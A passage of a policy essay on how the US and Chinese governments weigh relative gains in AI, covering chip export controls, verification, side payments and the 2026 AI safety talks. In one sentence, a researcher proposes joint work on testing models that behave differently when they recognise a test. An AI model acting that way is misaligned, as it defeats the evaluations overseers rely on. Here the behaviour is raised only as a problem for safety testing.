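Sceptics object that the country that is behind always has more to learn. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when nuclear cooperation began after the political opening of the 1970s, the United States was ahead in every area and China was eager to learn. If the same happened in AI, even a project on safety could leave China with better engineers and a smaller gap to close.

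A good example for the sceptics is the Chinese rocket that failed in 1996, destroying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral's engineers took part in a review of the accident, and the US government later accused the company of giving China information that could also improve its missiles. Loral settled for $20 million. The review was meant to prevent another accident, but making a rocket more reliable also improves it.

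But the leader can still benefit from a project that helps the follower more. If safety research saves each side 5 and also improves China's models by 1, the United States gets 5 and China gets 6. Washington should refuse only if its k is above 5. So the sceptics may be wrong to reject the project even if they are right that China would gain more. Their objection is stronger when the project transfers a capability that China could not soon develop itself, or one that threatens the American deterrent.

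The size of the lead also matters. Chinese open-weight models were only about three months behind when Raschka measured the gap, so their developers would soon have acquired many of the techniques they could learn from American researchers anyway. The sceptics' case is strongest when cooperation means a slowdown, because that gives the follower time as well as information.

### When inspection reveals too much

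Agreed limits on AI need a way to detect cheating. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors would need to see more than any state would allow in order to verify a limit.

They look at how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely people use it. In 1964, American and Soviet missiles used launch pads much like those for space rockets. The United States wanted inspectors to check a proposed freeze on missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the 1970s both countries kept missiles in underground silos, which satellites could count, and they agreed to limits without inspectors. Nuclear reactors are harder to judge from outside, but they are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors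 who visit one learn little about anything else.

AI has neither advantage. The same model might plan deliveries or drone attacks, and both companies and armed forces use such models widely. An inspector looking for a banned military use might also see algorithms, training data and weaknesses in other weapons. The leader may have more to hide. If a limit is worth 5 to each side, but the follower's inspectors learn secrets worth 3 and the leader's learn secrets worth 1, each side gains what it learns and loses what the other learns. The leader again ends up with 3 and the follower with 7.

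This argument is more convincing for military uses of AI than for limits on the largest training runs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that training a frontier model may continue to require big data centres, which are relatively easy to watch. Inspectors could also check how much computing power a company had used without seeing the model itself. The methods are still immature, and better algorithms may eventually let companies train dangerous models on less hardware.

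Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise, rather than restricting AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree to run military AI on separate hardware or networks, or to put a digital mark in it that inspectors could check. Members would refuse military AI to countries that did not follow the rules. Their main model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports.

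They expect companies to join because governments are big customers and staying out can be expensive. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year.

A digital mark proves that a system is military, but a government that wanted to cheat could leave it out. Separate hardware would be harder to fake. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the incentive to cheat must be small, and one of their conditions is that reaching AGI first must not let a state eliminate its rivals. Secure second-strike forces would help meet that condition. A cartel would benefit the two leaders more than other countries, which could make the leaders' gains more even but give the others a reason to stay out.

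### Side payments

The most direct way to even out a lopsided deal is for the side that gains more to pay the other. If China paid the United States 5 as part of the 10-and-20 deal, each would gain 15, so the payment would never have to be larger, however high k is. A smaller payment would often be enough. A US government with a k of 1.5 would refuse the original deal, but a payment of 1.25 would make it indifferent, since it would then gain 11.25 and China 18.75.

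Rivals have made such payments. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea because it was destroying the herds. Japan and Canada gave up the most because they had few breeding islands. In return, the United States and Russia each promised 15% of the skins they took on land to Japan and another 15% to Canada. The herds recovered, and the agreement lasted until Japan left it in 1941. Between 1993 and 2013, the United States paid Russia about $17 billion for uranium from the equivalent of 20,000 dismantled warheads and used the uranium as fuel in power stations.

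Gains from AI are harder to measure than sealskins or tonnes of uranium. Each government would have a reason to exaggerate how much it minded the gap, since a US government that convincingly claimed a k of 3 could demand a payment of 2.86 instead of 1.25. Money may also be poor compensation for a military advantage, and paying a rival would be unpopular at home. If the United States slowed down and China owed it 2, Beijing would probably find it easier to buy American services than to pay the US government directly.

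### Linked issues and small steps

Governments can also combine a deal that favours one side with a deal that favours the other. The slowdown brings the United States 3 and China 7, while the limit on open-weight models brings the United States 7 and China 3. Together they bring each side 10, so the gap disappears and k drops out again. Each government might reject the deal that favours its rival if it were offered alone, but both could sign the two deals together.

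Linking issues also means that a dispute over one can disrupt cooperation on the others. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks and cooperation against drug trafficking, though both had little to do with the visit. A package is also unbalanced if one part takes effect years before the other, because the side that gets its share first can then walk away.

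Small steps reduce that danger. If the two countries divide the 10-and-20 deal into ten parts worth 1 and 2, a side that cheats can gain little before the other stops. Each government also learns how the other behaves. But all ten steps still put China 10 ahead, so going slowly helps with relative gains only if the United States can stop when the gap starts to worry it, or reverse steps it has already taken.

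How easily cooperation can be reversed depends on what the two countries share. An American company can end a Chinese customer's access to a model that runs on the company's computers, but it cannot take back a technique that Chinese engineers have learned. Even after losing access, the customer may keep some of the benefit if it has used the model to train its own.

### Sharing the benefits of AGI

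Before anyone develops AGI, two governments could agree that whoever gets there first will share the benefits. Suppose the winner would otherwise get 100 and the loser nothing. Spending 5 to raise the chance of winning by ten percentage points would bring an expected 10, so both would spend it. If they agreed that the winner would get 60 and the loser 40, the same effort would bring an expected 2, which is less than the 5 spent. Sharing would therefore weaken the incentive to race as well as reduce the final gap between them.

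The weakness is the commitment problem Powell described. Once a country has AGI, it may decide to keep the 40, and the loser could not credibly threaten nuclear war over unpaid royalties. Mueller says rewards for restraint work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. The leading country could give its rival regular access to new models from the start, instead of promising one large payment later. But sharing technology can also help the rival attack, so the leading country would have to choose carefully what to share.

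### Bringing in other countries

Snidal found that relative gains matter less among many states, which gives the United States and China a reason to include others. About 30 countries, including both of them, supported an international scientific report on AI safety in 2024. If many countries use the same safety standards, a US official has less reason to see the standards as a concession to China. A third country could also host shared tests, or hold deposits from both sides and release them only if both kept their promises.

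With more members, more governments could also block a decision or leak a secret, and the contest at the frontier would still be between the United States and China. A third country could report that one of them had broken a limit on training runs, but it could not force the violator to stop.

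## What do chip controls and the 2026 AI talks show about how the two governments weigh gains?

A new American rule restricting Chinese access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. On the same day, President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where, by the American account, the two agreed on a limit to the military use of AI. Policies like these are better evidence than surveys of how governments weigh gains, because governments give something up to adopt them. But they are harder to interpret than an experiment, because many things changed at once.

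### What each theory predicts

If secure deterrence makes relative gains matter less, the United States and China should sell each other most AI products whenever a sale is profitable, even if the buyer gains more. They should mainly restrict products that could weaken a nuclear arsenal or help in a limited war, such as one over Taiwan. If relative gains still matter, each should withhold whatever would help the other's technology and economy grow, even if its own companies lose money. Under either theory, rivals should discuss shared dangers, where the gains are nearly even, so such talks are little evidence for one theory over the other.

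A government that cares only about its own total might still refuse to sell chips if it expects cyberattacks, so a refusal doesn't prove that it cares about the gap with its rival. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Grieco's formula, the expected damage from such attacks would lower V, the government's own payoff, and leave k, its sensitivity to the gap, unchanged. A rule that explicitly compares the two countries would be clearer evidence about k.

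### As large a lead as possible

In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones, such as advanced chips. China could previously improve its chips without worrying Washington as long as American chips improved too, but now any Chinese advance that narrowed the lead was a setback. Sullivan's goal went further than Grieco's theory, in which states mainly try not to fall behind.

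Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules a year later, after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China. In December 2024 the bureau added more equipment and a type of fast memory that AI chips need. It said some of the new controls were meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in countries of concern. By then the United States was trying to reduce what China could make as well as what it could buy.

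In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip licensing to the whole world and added controls on the trained parameters of some closed models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and American allies protested, and that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

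The Biden administration gave mainly military reasons for these controls, including China's use of advanced computing to develop nuclear and other weapons. These reasons fit the hopeful view, which allows restrictions on military technology. But a government worried about a particular weapon would normally want only a lead large enough to counter it. Sullivan's aim had no such limit, which suggests that he valued the lead itself, or thought that nobody could tell how large a lead the United States would need.

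### Selling chips with a ceiling

Trump has changed policy on chip sales several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25%. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

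The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips, but would now consider each application on its merits. An exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay American orders. An American laboratory has to test the chips, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number of the same product shipped to American customers.

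The bureau explained that the conditions were partly intended to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The rule therefore allows a profitable sale while showing an explicit concern for relative position. That concern is about being overtaken, since a government that wanted the largest possible lead would not have approved the sale.

Whether the cap protects the American lead depends on whether the lead is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of computing power and China has 150. American customers then buy another 100 units of a chip and Chinese customers buy 50, the most the cap allows. The American lead grows from 850 units to 900, but the ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls from 6.7 to 5.5. Without the Chinese sales, the lead would have grown to 950 units.

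The US government's 25% fee could make the gains more even only if Chinese buyers end up paying it. Suppose a chip costs 30 to make, sells for 100 and is worth 250 to its Chinese buyer. The United States gains 70 and China gains 150, so Washington should refuse the sale if k exceeds about 0.9. If Nvidia raises the price to 125 to cover the fee, the gains become 95 and 125, and Washington should refuse only if k exceeds about 3.2. If Nvidia has to keep the price at 100, the fee only moves money from an American company to the US Treasury.

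Selling chips to China can also serve a relative aim. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He was defending sales of the H20, which he described as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. By this argument, sales slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by taking their customers. The decision to sell is therefore weaker evidence that the US government is seeking absolute gains than it first appears.

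### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad, including chips more advanced than any they could buy. The bureau's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such companies with that much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau now also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

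Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a group of chips can do. That equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips with the same processing performance as the H200, which is nearly three times the threshold. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a modest service, but the data centre would need a licence before the company could train a large model there.

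The bureau states that the restrictions will "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. But it exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and videos, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. Chinese companies are very good at these systems and earn a lot from them. If Washington mainly wanted to hold back China's economy, it would have had little reason to exempt them. The exemption seems to reflect concern about gains that China could easily turn into power, as Grieco would expect, more than hostility to every Chinese gain.

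The military and civilian effects are still hard to separate because military and civilian models need the same chips. The bureau lists weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation among the uses it wants to prevent. Only weapons and cyber-espionage could plausibly threaten the American nuclear deterrent. The United States would have reason to worry about the other two even if its submarines were perfectly safe.

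### Chinese controls

China has used its own export controls differently, mostly to influence American policy. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring licences to export several rare earths. In late September, the United States extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. China announced much wider controls in October. These covered some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case approval when the materials were for advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and each government suspended its latest measures for a year.

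Suppose the American ownership rule would make the United States lose 1 unit and China lose 5. A US government with k above 0.25 would want the rule. But if China responds with controls that make the United States lose 6 more and China lose 2 more, each country loses 7 in total. The United States then has no relative gain, and its government would be better off if both measures were dropped, whatever its k. Retaliation can therefore persuade a government that cares about relative gains to drop a measure, as long as the retaliation hurts that government's country more than the country retaliating.

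In November 2026 both governments extended the truce, but only by two months. The table lists the main measures as of early December.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US sales of chips up to the H200 to China | Allowed case by case, up to half of American shipments |
| US sales of more advanced chips to China | Officials presume refusal |
| Large-scale rental of American chips to Chinese companies | Data centres need a licence |
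| US restrictions on firms owned by listed companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's export ban on 16 American organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China's ban on selling dual-use goods to the US military | In force |

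The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) set out the American extension, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported the corresponding Chinese one. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) tied that suspension directly to the trade talks. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gave the new date for the metals in the table, which are used in chips and weapons.

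In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, of a research academy under China's commerce ministry, called the extension for metals a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". He said the controls protect China's national security and help prevent greater international instability, partly by sending clear signals. Global Times is a state newspaper, but the record supports part of his account, since a government that mainly wanted to deny the United States these metals would not have suspended the ban for more than a year. China has kept its ban on sales to the US military, which suggests that it too is more willing to bargain over commercial gains than military ones.

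### Why China does not buy every chip it can

Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips. In the summer of 2025, regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and told Chinese companies to avoid it. In November 2026 Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he put down to China's efforts to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind in chipmaking.

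Chinese officials probably refused because they expect imports to leave China worse off in the long run. Suppose the chips would bring Chinese companies 10 now, but China would lose 7 in skills and later production because its own chipmakers would sell less. If the expected loss from a sudden American cut-off is another 5, buying the chips would leave China 2 worse off overall, so a government that cared only about its own total would refuse. Grieco's formula does not explain this refusal, because if a chip is worth more to China than the profit is to the United States, a high k should make China even keener to buy it.

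This is close to List's argument for protecting young industries, and the American restrictions have made it stronger. Each US policy change gives Chinese officials more reason to expect another, and Lutnick's remark about addiction is unlikely to have reassured them.

### What have the restrictions cost?

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025 because of the H20 restrictions, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, when its total sales were about $47 billion. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) covers American export controls on Chinese companies more generally, and estimates that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value after the government restricted sales to their customers.

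Chinese controls have cost the United States less, measured across the whole economy. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. Rare earths are harder to replace quickly. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it was short of rare-earth magnets.

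China's losses from the chip controls are much less clear. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Both statements suggest a serious shortage, but neither shows how much China has lost as a result.

Without that figure, nobody can work out k from the American restrictions. If the United States loses 1 unit from a restriction and China loses 5, imposing it implies a k above 0.25. If China loses only 1.5, because Chinese companies find other chips or use the ones they have more efficiently, imposing it implies a k above 2. American officials could also have overestimated how much China would lose.

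The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put top Chinese models about 15% behind their American rivals on benchmarks early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. The gap might have narrowed sooner without the controls. A chip shortage may also limit the number of people a Chinese model can serve more than it lowers the model's test scores.

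### From New York to Shenzhen

The two governments have discussed AI risks while these restrictions came and went. Officials first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing was ready to carry out what Trump and Xi had agreed on AI, as Wen and Ma (2026) reported in *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*.

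On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that they discussed AI but gives little detail. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

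Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua confirmed the agreement the next day in *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but found no major breakthroughs.

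Neither government accepted a limit on its own AI development. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and called for the two to work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

American specialists at a Brookings Institution event in October had modest hopes for the November round. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted regular talks and proposed technical exchanges on problems such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable template yet, because the two sides see the risks differently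 and lack the data to negotiate limits.

Bessent set out the American plans in a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of them, according to Reuters' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Reuters stressed his view that the countries should have no illusions about their differences, while the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix, in *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), stressed his remark that common goals should come before competing interests. Someone who read only one of these reports could easily misjudge how willing Bessent was to cooperate. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, said at the same dinner that cooperation should be the main theme and that the two sides should manage their differences properly.

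Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not be allowed to carry out major military actions on its own. This covers more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate expert session, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. The leaders' meeting may have been the promised November round of talks, or that round may have been delayed.

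The pledge would be easy to honour if both armed forces already intended to keep people in charge of major decisions. It also affects both countries about equally, so a government with any k could sign it. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". Sharing the best American testing methods would be better evidence of how Washington weighs gains, since those methods could help Chinese developers improve their models.

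### Guardrails and falling behind

Trump's statements about restraint have usually compared the United States with China. Reuters reported that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to another Reuters report, *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Taken literally, that would allow rules that reduced or even eliminated the US lead, which Sullivan's aim would not. But a remark to reporters is weak evidence of what Trump would sign, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes him warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI should stay under human control.

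In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for laws requiring outside tests of the most advanced models and allowing the government to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

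A delay of 60 to 90 days could use up between about two-thirds and nearly all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured if Chinese companies did not also wait. The loss might be smaller, since American companies could continue other work during the wait and have unreleased models that Raschka could not measure. Amodei has long supported chip controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that they could determine whether China matched the United States in powerful AI, and that a temporary American lead might become permanent if AI helped to build better AI. For someone who holds both views, controls on China make it safer for American companies to slow down. A Chinese official might see the same combination as a plan to keep China behind while asking it to cooperate.

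Chinese leaders have called for international rules more readily than Trump has. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Such an organisation might well make AI safer. It would also suit China, which is short of chips and wants access to technology. Opposing global rules likewise suits the United States, which has the strongest models.

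Some Chinese scholars put more weight on competition. Yan Xuetong, a realist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, predicted in *The Age of Uneasy Peace* (2019) that nuclear weapons would help prevent open war between the two countries, which would compete over markets and technology instead. The chip controls since 2022 fit his prediction well.

### Lobbying, bargaining and doubts about deterrence

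Companies and officials with their own interests have also shaped these policies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for years to keep selling to China. He resigned in November 2026 after revelations about a relationship with an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials were investigating over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The rule on rented chips followed within days. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites CNN's account of divisions in the administration, including a dispute between Bessent and Lutnick in the White House Situation Room.

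Commerce officials then announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Agencies rarely say this about their own regulations. Bessent's department was therefore working on the restriction while he was preparing the talks, so differing goals between departments cannot alone explain the mixture of cooperation and denial.

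Bargaining explains some measures better than others. The suspensions now expire in January, a few weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, so each side can still offer to extend its suspension or threaten to let its controls return. The two governments are also discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country. Washington has been willing to suspend its ownership rule, but Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" against selling China any chip better than the H200. If the United States gave up that limit in exchange for cheaper rare earths or larger soybean sales, the case that it cares mainly about relative gains in AI would look much weaker.

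American officials may also doubt that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, and the public record does not rule this out. Such doubts might explain why the United States has chip controls at all, since even a government that accepts the hopeful view would restrict chips if it did not expect deterrence to hold. They do not easily explain why the United States loosened and then tightened the controls in the same year, because the nuclear balance hardly changed between January 2026, when the administration agreed to sell the H200, and November, when it restricted rentals.
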